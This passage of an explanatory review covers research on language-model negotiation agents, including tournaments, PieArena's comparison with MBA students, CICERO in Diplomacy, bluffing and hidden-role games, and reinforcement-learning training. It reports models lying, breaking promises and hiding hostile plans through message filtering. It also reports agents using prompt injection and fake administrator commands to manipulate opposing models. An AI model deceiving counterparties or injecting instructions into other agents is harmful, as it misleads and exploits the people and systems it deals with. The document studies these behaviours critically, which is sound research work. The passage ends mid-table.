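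The submitted agents met in a round-robin tournament of more than 180,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. The researchers scored how much value each agent created with its counterpart, how much it claimed, how efficiently it negotiated and what impression it made on the other side. The opposing agents, also language models, reported that impression after the talks, so the last score does not measure human satisfaction.

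The analysis placed agents on two scales that psychologists use to describe people, warmth and dominance. Warmth includes being friendly and sympathetic and trying to understand the other party's needs without judging them. Dominance means assertiveness and control. The scales are separate, so a negotiator can be both warm and dominant. Warmer agents did better on all the main measures of performance, while more dominant agents were especially good at claiming value.

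MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt told it to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and it made so few deals that it struggled to claim any value, although many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to win.

An agent that drives its counterparts away can earn less overall, even if the deals it closes are excellent. For example, a hypothetical agent that takes 80% of the surplus in each deal but closes only half its negotiations gets 40% of what was available, while one that takes 55% and closes 95% of them gets about 52%.

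Dominance had no significant effect on the deal rate across all the entries, so the problem with ruthless agents may be their coldness more than their ambition. An entry called "Therapist 2.0" fits this explanation. Its prompt said "You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist" and told it to put rapport above everything else, but also to use what it learned by listening to get as much as possible from the deal. According to MIT Sloan, the agent was good at closing deals, creating value and claiming it, and its counterparts rated it well.

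Entrants wrote their own prompts, so the study can't show that warmth caused the better results. People who asked for a warm agent may also have written clearer instructions. Researchers could test this by adding or removing only the warm language in the same prompts. The transcripts offer some support for a causal link, since expressions of gratitude and frequent questions were associated with reaching deals. Questions also have a practical use, because an agent that asks what a landlord cares about can find trades it would otherwise miss.

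Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, also told Walsh that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal. A party with poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other side treats it. This limits how far the tournament's results apply to cases such as a small supplier that depends on one large customer.

Some successful tactics would make little sense against a person. One entry that was very good at claiming value used prompt injection (inserting text that a language model mistakes for instructions), which led opposing agents to reveal private information. Its counterparts rated the impression it made in the bottom 12% of all agents, and this lowered its overall rank because the scoring counted impressions as well as value. A commercial buyer might not care about that penalty, so the competition's scoring may understate how attractive such an attack would be in practice.

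The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared more thoroughly than people usually can. Its prompt made it analyse its role, weigh the issues and set a walk-away point before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. Its success is compatible with the weak results for extra reasoning in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' games, because NegoMate's prompt specified what to think about, which a larger reasoning budget doesn't do.

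### Exercises from a business school

The MIT competition had no human negotiators for comparison, but Zhu and colleagues included students from an MBA negotiation course in PieArena. Two of its exercises are negotiations over job offers with several terms, including salary, start date and location. Another is over the licence whose value depends on regulatory approval. The rest include a homeowner haggling with a contractor over a quote and a property sale in which the two sides negotiate only the price. In each exercise, the sides exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds, and a program converts the final contract into payoffs.

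The researchers began with 326 models and kept 13. To qualify, a model had to walk away reliably when no deal suited both sides and complete a job-offer negotiation without accepting less than its walk-away value. The 13 models almost always respected their walk-away values, partly because the researchers had selected them for doing so, and a principal who uses a different model shouldn't expect the same reliability.

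To rank the models, the researchers had to separate skill from luck in the draw, since some roles are easier than others. They assume that the average share of the surplus going to model *i* against model *j* is

1 / (1 + e^−η), with η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + γ*x* + φₛ.

Here θ is each model's skill, φₛ is the advantage of playing *i*'s role in exercise *s*, and γ is the effect of speaking first, with *x* equal to 1 if *i* speaks first and −1 if it speaks second. The first version of the paper used a normal distribution for how results vary around this average. A revised version uses a beta distribution, which can't produce shares below 0 or above 1.

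In the contractor exercise, φ was 0.477 and γ was −0.158 for models without added components, so speaking first was a disadvantage. Between two equally skilled models, the one in the favoured role would get about 58% of the surplus when it spoke first and 65% when it spoke second. Without corrections for role and turn order, a ranking could reflect this advantage rather than skill. Including both corrections reduced the statistical model's squared prediction error by about 16%, but its predictions for single negotiations were still off by an average of 14 percentage points, so a higher-ranked model will often lose an individual negotiation.

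GPT-5 clearly led when price was the only issue, but the leading models performed too similarly to rank when there were several issues. Adding the components that track the other side's preferences and plan each round helped weaker models catch up. With these components, GPT-5 led the multi-issue exercises, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-3. A firm with a mid-range model could close some of the gap by improving the software around it.

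### GPT-5 against MBA students

Zhu and colleagues collected 167 sessions with students at the end of their course. In 23 of them, pairs of students negotiated a job offer with each other and averaged 87.4% of the maximum joint value. Pairs of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 agents did significantly better on the same exercise. Without the added components, pairs of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse than the students, but no model did significantly worse when the components were included.

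In the remaining sessions, students negotiated directly against GPT-5. They completed 89 sessions of the property sale during the last lecture, and the main analysis uses a balanced set of 68 that ended in a deal. On average, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus and the students 39.7%. GPT-5 did significantly better than the students both with and without the added components, which made no significant difference to its share.

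But the students always played the seller and GPT-5 the buyer. In the contractor exercise, the favoured role alone earned a model about 62% of the surplus against an equally skilled model, before allowing for who spoke first. If the buyer had a similar advantage in the property sale, it could account for all of GPT-5's lead. The seller might equally have had the advantage, in which case GPT-5 did better than the figures suggest. The researchers could test this by having students play the buyer, or by pairing students with each other in the property sale.

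The second comparison used a job offer negotiation with seven issues. This time the students played both roles against GPT-5, which had the added components. They had just been coached in this kind of negotiation and completed the exercise in their own time as a final assignment. In a balanced set of 40 successful negotiations, the students took 53.8% of the surplus, a lead that wasn't statistically significant.

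This result is weak evidence that the two sides were equal. A rough calculation from the reported significance test puts the students' true average share between about 47% and 61%. A share of about 61% would be as large a win for the students as GPT-5 had in the property sale.

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, describes these findings as "systematic evidence of AGI-level performance". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, and no sample of negotiations could establish that. The latest version is more restrained, and the title claims only "MBA-level" performance. A short post on the forum LessWrong, *PieArena Language Agents Negotiating Against Yale MBAs*, makes the stronger claim that the team's agents "outperform trained Yale MBAs". That is true of the property sale, where the team's components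 added nothing significant to GPT-5's result, but not of the job offer, where the students did slightly better.

The evidence shows only that one model from 2025 was competitive with recently trained students at one business school in two short text-based exercises, and beat them in one. The study didn't test experienced professional negotiators. It also doesn't show the upper limit of what AI can do, because laboratories have released stronger models since GPT-5.

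### Lies, sums and formatting

PieArena also used a judge to check the transcripts for lies. Without the added components, the lie rate was 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 33.9% for GPT-5.2, 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 16.1% for Grok-3 and 11.3% for Grok-4. The lie rate doesn't measure how often the other side believed the lies or lost anything as a result.

Models often lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23.3% in the multi-issue exercises to 50.4% in the price exercise, and o4-mini-high's rose from 6.4% to 46.8%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that price haggling relies on claims nobody can check, such as another contractor's lower quote. Another reason, based on cheap-talk theory, may be that a buyer and seller haggling over one price have almost entirely opposed interests.

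Lying brought little benefit. For each one-unit increase in the gap between two models' lie rates, the model that lied more got only 3.23 percentage points more of the surplus, though the link is statistically clear and the researchers call it strong. If one unit means the full range from never lying to always lying, the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 would correspond to less than one point. Grok-4 also achieved competitive results with its low lie rate. A principal who insisted on an honest agent would therefore have given up very little on average in these exercises.

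GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 received the highest reputation scores, although GPT-5.2 was among the models that lied most often. Counterparties who judge an agent by how pleasant and fair it seems may have no warning that it is misleading them.

Newer models were much better at arithmetic. GPT-5.2 made no errors, and GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% for GPT-4.1. Grok-4 was right 93.5% of the time and Grok-3 only 15.3%. Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still got middling negotiation results, which suggests that a model can bargain passably by following familiar patterns even when it can't work out what an offer is worth. The added components made some models' arithmetic worse. In the multi-issue exercises, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 56.8%, possibly because it had too much to keep track of.

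Claude models had a different weakness, which was formatting. Only 68.3% of Claude Opus 4.5's final outputs and 61.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's followed the required format. The invalid outputs often contained the correct contract with an added explanation. A person could easily read such an answer, but software that expects only the contract might reject it, and an agreed deal could fall through.

### What a rank depends on

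An agent's ranking depends on its opponents, so it can change even if the agent doesn't. Suppose a ruthless agent takes 80% of the surplus from opponents that give in but gets nothing from firm ones, because they walk away. A fair-minded agent takes 50% from both. The ruthless agent ranks higher only if more than 62.5% of the field gives in. PieArena's formula can't fully represent this pattern because it gives each model a single skill score that applies against every opponent.

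The 15,000-negotiation tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran can give a very precise estimate of an agent's average result against the tournament's own field. That average may not carry over to a market with different agents, and running more negotiations doesn't solve this problem. A table showing how each model did against each opponent would be more useful to a firm that knows whom it will face. The firm could also test its agent against several likely counterparties before letting it negotiate.

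The prompt and the communication channel can change a ranking too. PieArena's added components reordered some of the models, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that changing the channel altered the providers' biases. The latter paper lists the surplus shares and provider rankings among the findings specific to the models tested, and the tendency to reach efficient agreements after long delays among those likely to be more general.

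The students in PieArena were doing coursework, and the MIT agents negotiated over imaginary chairs and flats. People may prepare harder, bluff less or call in a colleague when their own money is at risk, as it is in real trades such as those in Anthropic's Project Deal. The MIT negotiations were also one-off, so the agents had no past dealings to remember and no future business to protect. A landlord who discovers that a tenant's agent lied can refuse to renew the lease, but the score in a one-off contest doesn't include that loss.

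## Games with three or more players

A third player changes a negotiation because each player can now make a deal with someone else. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara must divide $90 by majority vote. Ana and Ben can agree to take $45 each and leave Cara with nothing. Cara can then offer Ben $50 and keep $40, and Ana can answer by offering Cara $45. Any division can be overturned, because the two players with the smallest shares hold at most $60 between them and can vote for a division that gives both of them more.

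An alliance lasts only until one of the allies gets a better offer, and a player who expects a betrayal may betray first. Reputation matters within a single game, because Cara can watch how Ana treats Ben before deciding whether to trust her. The same message can also mean different things to different players. "My army is going south" reassures a neighbour to the north and alarms one to the south. A player who tells them different things has to remember who heard what, and the neighbours may compare what they were told.

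### Why equilibrium play stops protecting a player

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. An equilibrium strategy gives a similar guarantee in any two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A player who uses one gets at least the equilibrium payoff on average, because an opponent could lower that payoff only by raising their own, and in equilibrium they can't do that by changing strategy.

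With three players, the guarantee disappears even if the game is zero-sum. Suppose each player puts $30 into a pot and secretly names one of the others. If two players name each other, they split the $90. Otherwise everyone gets their money back. It is an equilibrium for all three to choose names at random, and each player then breaks even on average. But if Ben and Cara agree to name each other every time, Ana loses $30 every round, whatever she does.

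Ben can hurt Ana even without an agreement. If he always names Cara while the other two keep choosing at random, he still breaks even, but Ana loses an average of $11.25 a round and Cara gains that amount. In a two-player zero-sum game, Ben couldn't change Ana's average winnings without changing his own.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that some methods of training a program against copies of itself, known as self-play, are certain to find a strategy that can't be beaten on average in balanced two-player zero-sum games. In games that involve cooperation, the copies may instead settle on conventions that people don't share, and unlimited computing power wouldn't fix this. One self-play program was superhuman at two-player versions of the board game Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several human players, even when the games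 involved no conversation. Self-play did work for multiplayer poker, perhaps because poker offers few chances to cooperate.

### How CICERO turned plans into messages

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets in Europe on the eve of the First World War. They compete for territories called supply centres, and a player who controls more than half of them wins. Each turn begins with private, non-binding conversations between pairs of players, and then everyone submits orders simultaneously. Units can support other players' units, so most conversations are about who will help whom.

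Meta's research team built CICERO to play Diplomacy with people in ordinary English. It combined a planning program with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The team trained it on games from the website webDiplomacy, 40,408 of which included conversations, with almost 13 million messages in total. According to Meta, CICERO predicted what every player would do, refined the prediction into a plan for itself and its partner, wrote several candidate messages, and filtered them.

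The prediction started from an imitation model, which estimated what a human player would do given the board and the conversation. Imitation alone is too trusting, because it takes little account of what a player stands to gain by breaking a promise. So the planner assumed that each player *i* chooses a strategy π to maximise

*u*ᵢ(π) − λ·*D*(π‖τ),

where *u*ᵢ is the player's expected result, τ is the imitation model's prediction, and *D* measures how far the strategy departs from that prediction. The probability of an action *a* then becomes proportional to τ(*a*)·exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ), where *Q* is the action's value to the player. The planner repeated this calculation until the predictions for the different players fitted together.

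Suppose England promises to withdraw a fleet, and the imitation model predicts an 80% chance that England will withdraw and a 20% chance that it will attack. If attacking is worth 0.1 more to England than withdrawing and λ is 0.1, the predicted chance of an attack rises to about 40%. If λ is 1, it rises only to about 22%. CICERO could therefore discount a promise that the sender would gain by breaking, without classifying the message as true or false.

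In one position, CICERO played France and offered England a truce. If England agreed to pull back in return for a matching withdrawal, CICERO predicted an 85% chance that England would keep its word, and pulled back too. If England replied that it couldn't trust France, CICERO predicted an attack about 90% of the time and defended its coast. If England also demanded that two French armies leave the coast, CICERO moved its fleet but kept the armies where they were.

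CICERO chose its own orders with a similar formula but set λ to only 0.003, so it could depart from its conversations more easily than it predicted people would depart from theirs. If a conversation made one action a hundred times less likely than another, that action lost only about 0.014 on the planner's value scale.

CICERO linked planning to conversation through *intents*, each a set of moves for itself and the player it was writing to. To train the language model to write from intents, the researchers had to label millions of human messages with the moves they implied. The moves that players later made were unreliable labels, since some players had lied and others had changed their minds. The researchers therefore trained a separate model on conversations that looked truthful, and used it to predict what the two players would have done if they had reached agreement and stopped talking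 after a given message. Its labels matched the messages 97% of the time on a small test, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

During play, CICERO's half of the intent was the move it planned to make that turn. For the other player's half, CICERO chose the move that was best for itself among those the player was reasonably likely to make. An intent in which CICERO enters Bulgaria with its partner's help might produce the message "Could you support me into BUL in return?" CICERO recomputed its intents every time it sent or received a message.

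Experts judged that 93% of messages written from intents fitted the plan, compared with 76% from a language model that saw neither the intents nor the board. Filters then removed many of the remaining errors. One set of 16 classifiers caught 83% of nonsensical messages in a test. Another filter caught 65% of messages that contradicted the plan. A third estimated how each message would change the other players' behaviour and dropped those likely to hurt CICERO, such as a message warning a neighbour of an imminent attack.

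### CICERO's record against people

Between August and October 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who didn't know that one of their opponents was a program. It averaged 25.8% of the points in a game, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. The average across all seven players in a game is about 14.3%. CICERO ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, came second among the 19 who played at least five, and won an eight-game tournament.

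In one conversation that Meta published, CICERO, playing Germany, asked France to return Munich and leave Holland alone. France asked for Liverpool and a promise not to attack London in return. CICERO accepted, and France agreed to withdraw. Meta chose the example, so it illustrates CICERO's best play better than its typical play.

The league gave players only five minutes to negotiate each turn. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this helped CICERO pass as a person, because people in a hurry also make odd mistakes.

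CICERO's wins also don't show that it communicated well. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 24 games in which people filled 69 seats and CICERO filled 99. CICERO won 20 of the games. But when the researchers had copies of CICERO play each other in 180 games, with three copies able to send messages and four silent, the best form of communication added only 0.2 supply centres, which was indistinguishable from zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Silent copies might do worse among people, who could refuse to ally with a player that never answers.

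The researchers also measured persuasion. Before each round of talks, people entered the moves they planned to make. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move that was not in their plan.

| Sender and recipient | Successful persuasion attempts | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to CICERO | 8.6% | 1.2% |
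| CICERO to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People were about twice as good as CICERO at changing another person's mind. However, these players knew that a program was in the game, and by the end they could identify it fairly reliably, so some may have resisted CICERO's suggestions because they came from a program.

### How honest was CICERO?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe CICERO as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and Meta presented honesty as one of CICERO's strengths. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, disputes this with examples from CICERO's games. CICERO broke deals it had agreed to and, according to the survey, made at least one commitment that it never intended to keep. It also told a lie implying that it had a girlfriend.

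Much of the disagreement is about what "honest" covers. CICERO wrote each message from the moves it planned at the time, but it replanned after every message and then played its latest plan. It could sincerely promise support and withdraw it a minute later, which would soon give a person a reputation for breaking promises. Only the small λ term directly pulled the planner towards its earlier conversation, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO didn't consider how its messages would affect relationships later in the game.

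The value filter also allowed CICERO to mislead without writing anything false. If CICERO planned to attack Germany, the filter could remove a message that revealed the attack and let through a friendly one about the North Sea. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies CICERO as deceptive because its definition depends on what a system causes others to accept, whatever the system's builders intended. Under a definition that requires a purpose, it is less clear whether CICERO was deceptive, although the filter did choose messages by their effect on CICERO's results.

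Wongkamjan and colleagues estimated how often CICERO broke its word, using a program that translated messages into moves and compared them with the sender's final orders. By that measure, CICERO broke commitments in a smaller share of its messages than people did, but it sent almost twice as many messages as a human player. The number of broken commitments per game was therefore similar, at about 1.3 for CICERO and 1.4 for a human player.

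Even those figures are rough, because only about half of the broken commitments the program flagged were real, and it missed vague promises, such as agreeing to an alliance. Some of the real ones may have been honest changes of plan. The figures support the claim that CICERO was no less reliable than the people it played with, but this is a modest standard of honesty because betrayal is common in the game.

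Human players trusted CICERO less than they trusted each other. They suspected a lie in 14.4% of CICERO's messages and 7.1% of those from other people. They also admitted to lying to CICERO more often, marking about 5.3% of their messages to it as lies, compared with 2.0% of their messages to people. The researchers suggest that people expected CICERO not to hold a grudge.

### Diplomacy with general-purpose models

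CICERO could only play Diplomacy. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested general-purpose models on a minimal version of the game, and only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o could finish it. Later that year, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) enabled much smaller models to complete full games with conversation by describing the board more helpfully. Its software listed each unit's neighbouring territories, nearest enemies and legal moves, and each model kept a private diary. A model's failure at a complex game can therefore reflect how researchers presented the game as well as the model's reasoning.

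Duffy and colleagues had each model play France in 20 games of Diplomacy against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The score combined survival, supply centres and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2, Kimi-K2 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 39.5, while the smallest models scored around 30. The differences among the leaders are well within the margin of error. Between 6% and 14% of orders were invalid, so even these models sometimes failed to follow the rules.

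Without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points. With messages, its lead fell to 0.65, a difference small enough that it could be chance. Other players had stayed on good terms with o3 even as its army grew, and the researchers suggest that o3 then hesitated to take territory from them. If so, messaging hurt the stronger player. This explanation is consistent with how alliances restrain both sides, but twenty noisy games per model are too few to establish it.

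Changing the prompt affected results more than switching between the leading models. Playing as France, Devstral-Small won three of ten games with the basic prompt and nine of ten with a prompt that discouraged caution in capital letters, including the line "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE". Rankings based on the basic prompt therefore partly reflect which models play aggressively without being told to.

The researchers also counted broken promises. They used GPT-4o as a judge to identify the promises that four models made in eight games each and to check them against the next set of orders.

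| Model | Neutrality | Defence | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues call these betrayal rates and read the pattern as strategic, since the models mostly kept the promises that required them to give up little. But much of the pattern may come from the models' difficulty in writing orders. A player keeps a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but must write a correct support order to keep a promise of support, and the researchers note elsewhere that models rarely use these orders and often get them wrong. The judge counted failures to act as broken promises. Separating deliberate betrayal from error would require checking whether the model's private diary shows that it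 planned to break the promise.

These rates aren't comparable with CICERO's either, because Duffy and colleagues divided by the number of promises, while Wongkamjan and colleagues divided by the number of messages, most of which contained no promises.

### One agreement for six parties

A planning dispute or a treaty needs one agreement that a whole group will accept, unlike Diplomacy, where players make many small deals and only one can win outright. Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of group negotiation in *LLM-Deliberation*, where six agents negotiated five issues in a development project, including its environmental impact and employment rules. Each agent had secret scores for the options on each issue and a minimum total score it needed. A deal succeeded if at least five of the six agents reached their minimums. Two parties, including the company behind the project, held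 vetoes.

If an agent without a veto becomes greedy and refuses every reasonable offer, the other five can still make a deal without it, but only if all five accept. Each of them then has a veto in practice. If the greedy agent holds one of the formal vetoes, the group has to meet its demands or go without a deal.

The researchers told one agent to pursue only its own score in some games and to sabotage the talks in others. Either change reduced the share of negotiations that ended in an acceptable deal. When all six agents cooperated, GPT-4 could often reach such a deal, while GPT-3.5 mostly failed. Both models are obsolete, but the arithmetic of the voting rule still applies to any group in which one member's agent has different instructions from the rest.

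### Three players trading chips

An experiment without conversation shows that the group's total can also hide how its members behave. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three players ten chips each of two, three or four colours. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player had a private value for every other colour, from $0.10 to $1.00. On each of nine turns, one player offered to trade chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two accepted or refused. If both accepted, the software randomly picked one of them to make the trade.

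A third player makes a selfish offer more attractive. Suppose Ana values blue chips at $0.90 and offers one green chip for each blue one. An opponent who considers only the current trade accepts if blue chips are worth less than $0.50 to them, and the probability of that is about 44%. With two opponents, the chance that at least one accepts rises to about 69%.

The 216 people in the experiment received their gains in real money. The researchers then repeated the same starting positions with groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, and groups of Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent keeps a list of the values its opponents might place on the chips and removes those that don't fit their actions. If both opponents refuse to give a blue chip for a green one, it infers that both value blue at $0.50 or more and uses this to choose its next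 offer.

In the three-colour game, people captured 59% of the largest possible gain for the group, and GPT-4o captured 62%. Across versions of the game, the Bayesian agents captured between 74% and 80%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro captured between 42% and 45%.

People and GPT-4o reached similar totals but made different offers. People usually asked for about as many chips as they gave, and some later said they had tried to be fair. GPT-4o tended to offer many chips for a few, sometimes at a loss to itself, and the other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted. It often committed chips early and then lacked them when a better trade was available. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave, and the other players often refused.

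The group's total depends only on who ends up with which chips, so it doesn't show how the players divided the gain. Qian and colleagues also never put GPT-4o and people in the same game, so the similar totals don't show that GPT-4o would do as well as the people it played against.

The models date from 2024. The researchers also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose valid trades in this game. More elaborate prompts didn't substantially improve GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro.

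### Bluffing on a budget

Players in the chip game couldn't bluff because everyone saw what was on offer. *CATTLE TRADE* (Müller and Müller, 2026) adapts a card game in which the main tactic is hiding an offer. Four players collect sets of four matching animals over 50 to 60 turns. A player's final score is the total value of their sets multiplied by the number of sets, so three sets worth a total of 1,250 score 3,750, while two sets worth a total of 1,800 score 3,600. A player therefore needs to know which sets the others are close to completing.

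Players get animals in two ways. In an auction, the player who runs it can sell to the highest bidder or pay that bidder the same amount and keep the animal. In a trade challenge, a player places money face down and demands animals from an opponent. The opponent can take the money unseen and hand over the animals, or make a hidden counter-offer, in which case the larger offer wins. Some money cards are worth zero, so three face-down cards might be worth 150 coins or nothing. A player who bluffs with only zero cards loses to any positive counter-offer.

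Across 242 games, Müller and Müller tested seven inexpensive models and three simple programs. TrackerAgent remembers every card and payment it has seen, SetRaceAgent chases complete sets, and EconomyAgent limits its spending. These are some of the results from 98 of the games:

| Player | Skill rating | Points per coin spent | Offers worth nothing | Auctions with a bid above its own money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
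| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 | 1.77 | 8.8% | 0.00% |
| TrackerAgent | 28.7 | 1.55 | 27.0% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 | 1.46 | 7.0% | 0.35% |
| SetRaceAgent | 27.3 | 1.46 | 23.0% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 23.9 | 0.70 | 17.0% | 0.49% |
| EconomyAgent | 22.1 | 0.78 | 30.6% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.5 | 0.23 | 25.7% | 1.20% |

The two best models bluffed least. The abstract of an earlier workshop version of *CATTLE TRADE*, based on 33 games with six models, also reported that pure bluffing did poorly. But TrackerAgent bluffed in 27% of its offers and still came second. Whom an agent bluffs seems to matter more than how often it bluffs. Gemini 3 Flash made empty offers to opponents who had run out of money and offered 500 coins or more to rich opponents competing for valuable animals. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite once challenged for a goose when it had no money cards, so a counter-offer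 of ten coins would have beaten it.

TrackerAgent outperformed six of the seven models by keeping track of public information. The models received the same information, but most didn't use it well over a long game. DeepSeek v3.2 once raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds in which nobody else was bidding. The price suggests that it mistook its own bid for a rival's, though it may have valued the card highly.

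The models ran at low reasoning effort and couldn't talk to each other. Stronger models with more time to think might avoid these errors. Conversation would let players organise against a leader, which they could do here only through their bids and trades.

### Telling lies and spotting them

A player who wins a bluffing game may be a good liar or may have gullible opponents. Hidden-role games such as Werewolf and Avalon help separate skill at lying from skill at detecting lies. In these games, a small group knows who its members are and tries to pass as part of the majority, which has to find them by talking and voting. A model that plays both sides against the same range of opponents can be rated separately as a deceiver and as a detective.

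*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tests language models in a text version of the video game. Most players are crew members with tasks to finish on a spaceship, and the rest are impostors who kill them and deny it when the group meets to vote. Of the 18 models tested, those trained with reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. If a buyer and a seller both used such models, each would have an agent that was better at misleading the other side than at protecting its owner from being misled.

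People, too, can be wary of lies without being good at detecting them. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' Diplomacy games, where players know that anyone may lie, players marked 45 of their messages to other people as lies, and the recipients suspected 162 messages. Only five messages were on both lists, so people caught about one lie in nine, and about 97% of their suspicions fell on messages that the sender hadn't marked as a lie.

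### When the rules allow lying

Diplomacy players accept that others may lie to them. A model that breaks a promise in the game may be playing the role that its prompt and the rules describe, so its rate of broken promises is a poor predictor of how it would treat a supplier or a tenant. But permission to lie isn't the only cause of lying, since some models also lied often in PieArena, whose exercises were ordinary business negotiations.

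CICERO's method could be used in other settings, even if its rate of lying would be different there. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* points out that writing messages from a plan, then filtering out those that would reveal hostile intentions, could work in any exchange of text. A purchasing agent could deceive a seller without being told to if it had a goal, a forecast of how the seller will react to each message, and a rule that drops messages that lower its expected profit.

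Gullibility is probably the behavior that transfers most easily from these games to other settings, because it doesn't depend on anyone having permission to lie. Duffy and colleagues set up a Diplomacy position in which every other power, played by Mistral-Small, treated Turkey as an enemy, and told Turkey's model to win them over by various methods. Lies worked in 11% of attempts, and appeals to reason, empathy and fairness rarely worked. Fake administrator commands ordering the recipient to obey improved Turkey's standing in 31% of attempts. The researchers tested only one model as the victim and hadn't warned it about such commands. An entry in MIT's negotiation contest succeeded with the same kind of attack in ordinary bargaining.

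## What happens when models are trained to win

Most of the agents described so far got their goals from a prompt and had no special training in bargaining. Researchers can also change the model itself through reinforcement learning, in which the model negotiates many times. After each complete conversation, a program or a judge turns the outcome into a number called the reward. An update then makes the model more likely to produce the words that came before a high reward.

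Suppose a model negotiates the sale of the same bicycle four times and captures 0%, 20%, 40% and 60% of the surplus. The average is 30%, so training makes the model's words in the last two conversations more likely and those in the first two less likely. But in the 60% conversation, the model conceded too much in round two, invented a rival buyer in round four, and gave a good reason for its price in round six. The reward doesn't show which of these raised the price, so the simplest training method gives all three the same credit.

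Much of this error averages out over thousands of conversations, because careless concessions appear more often in the unprofitable ones. But if inventing a rival buyer raises the price, averaging won't remove the lie. The seller's reward doesn't account for the buyer's loss or for whether the seller told the truth.

### Books, hats and balls

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, used reinforcement learning on small neural networks that negotiated in English. The networks played the item-division game described earlier, here with five to seven items worth 10 points in total to each player. Both players got nothing if they failed to agree or if they recorded different deals. The researchers collected 5,808 conversations between people and trained a network to imitate them. The network wrote fluently but compromised too readily.

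The researchers then tried two ways of making the network a tougher negotiator. In the first, one copy of the network negotiated with a fixed copy and learned from its own scores. Later words got more credit for the score, and a word 20 places from the end got about 36% as much as the last word.

The other method was planning. Before sending a message, the agent wrote ten candidates, simulated five complete continuations of each, and chose the candidate with the best average score. A model trained by imitation tends to accept offers because there are few ways to say yes and many possible counter-offers. Simulating the rest of the conversation can show that a counter-offer would score higher than accepting.

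The agents then played people who believed they were talking to other people.

| Agent | Agent's score | Person's score | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

These scores count a failed negotiation as zero. With both methods, the agent outscored people 8.0 to 7.1 in the deals it closed, but it closed so few that its overall score was no better than the imitator's. The people it faced lost 1.6 points on average. Against the imitator it did far better, scoring 8.3 to 4.2 and reaching agreement 94.4% of the time. It had trained against a partner that gave in, but people were more willing to let the talks fail.

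Lewis and colleagues also found that the agents sometimes feigned interest in an item worth nothing to them. For example, an agent can demand hats it doesn't want, then give them up in return for the balls. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and people in the training conversations were generally honest. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the agents learned to deceive. The tactic does mislead the other player about the agent's values, but the examples don't show how often it happened or whether the agent represented the other player's beliefs.

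When the researchers updated both copies of the network at once, the messages drifted away from human language. The reward counted only points, so it didn't penalize messages that departed from normal English as long as both copies could use them. They therefore kept one copy fixed and trained the other, with one update on human conversations after every four reinforcement updates.

### A tournament of five models

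Bergemann and colleagues trained modern models in the simulator described earlier. Agents in the simulator make binding offers through tool calls (commands that software can read), so a program can compute the reward.

First, the researchers ran a tournament to see how five leading models of 2025 bargained without this training. Each of the 25 buyer-seller pairings negotiated over the same 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. For 200 of the products, no price suited both sides. The researchers measured how often agents broke their own price limits, what share of the surplus they got, and how often they reached a deal.

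| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Share as seller | As buyer, counting failed talks as zero | As seller, counting failed talks as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
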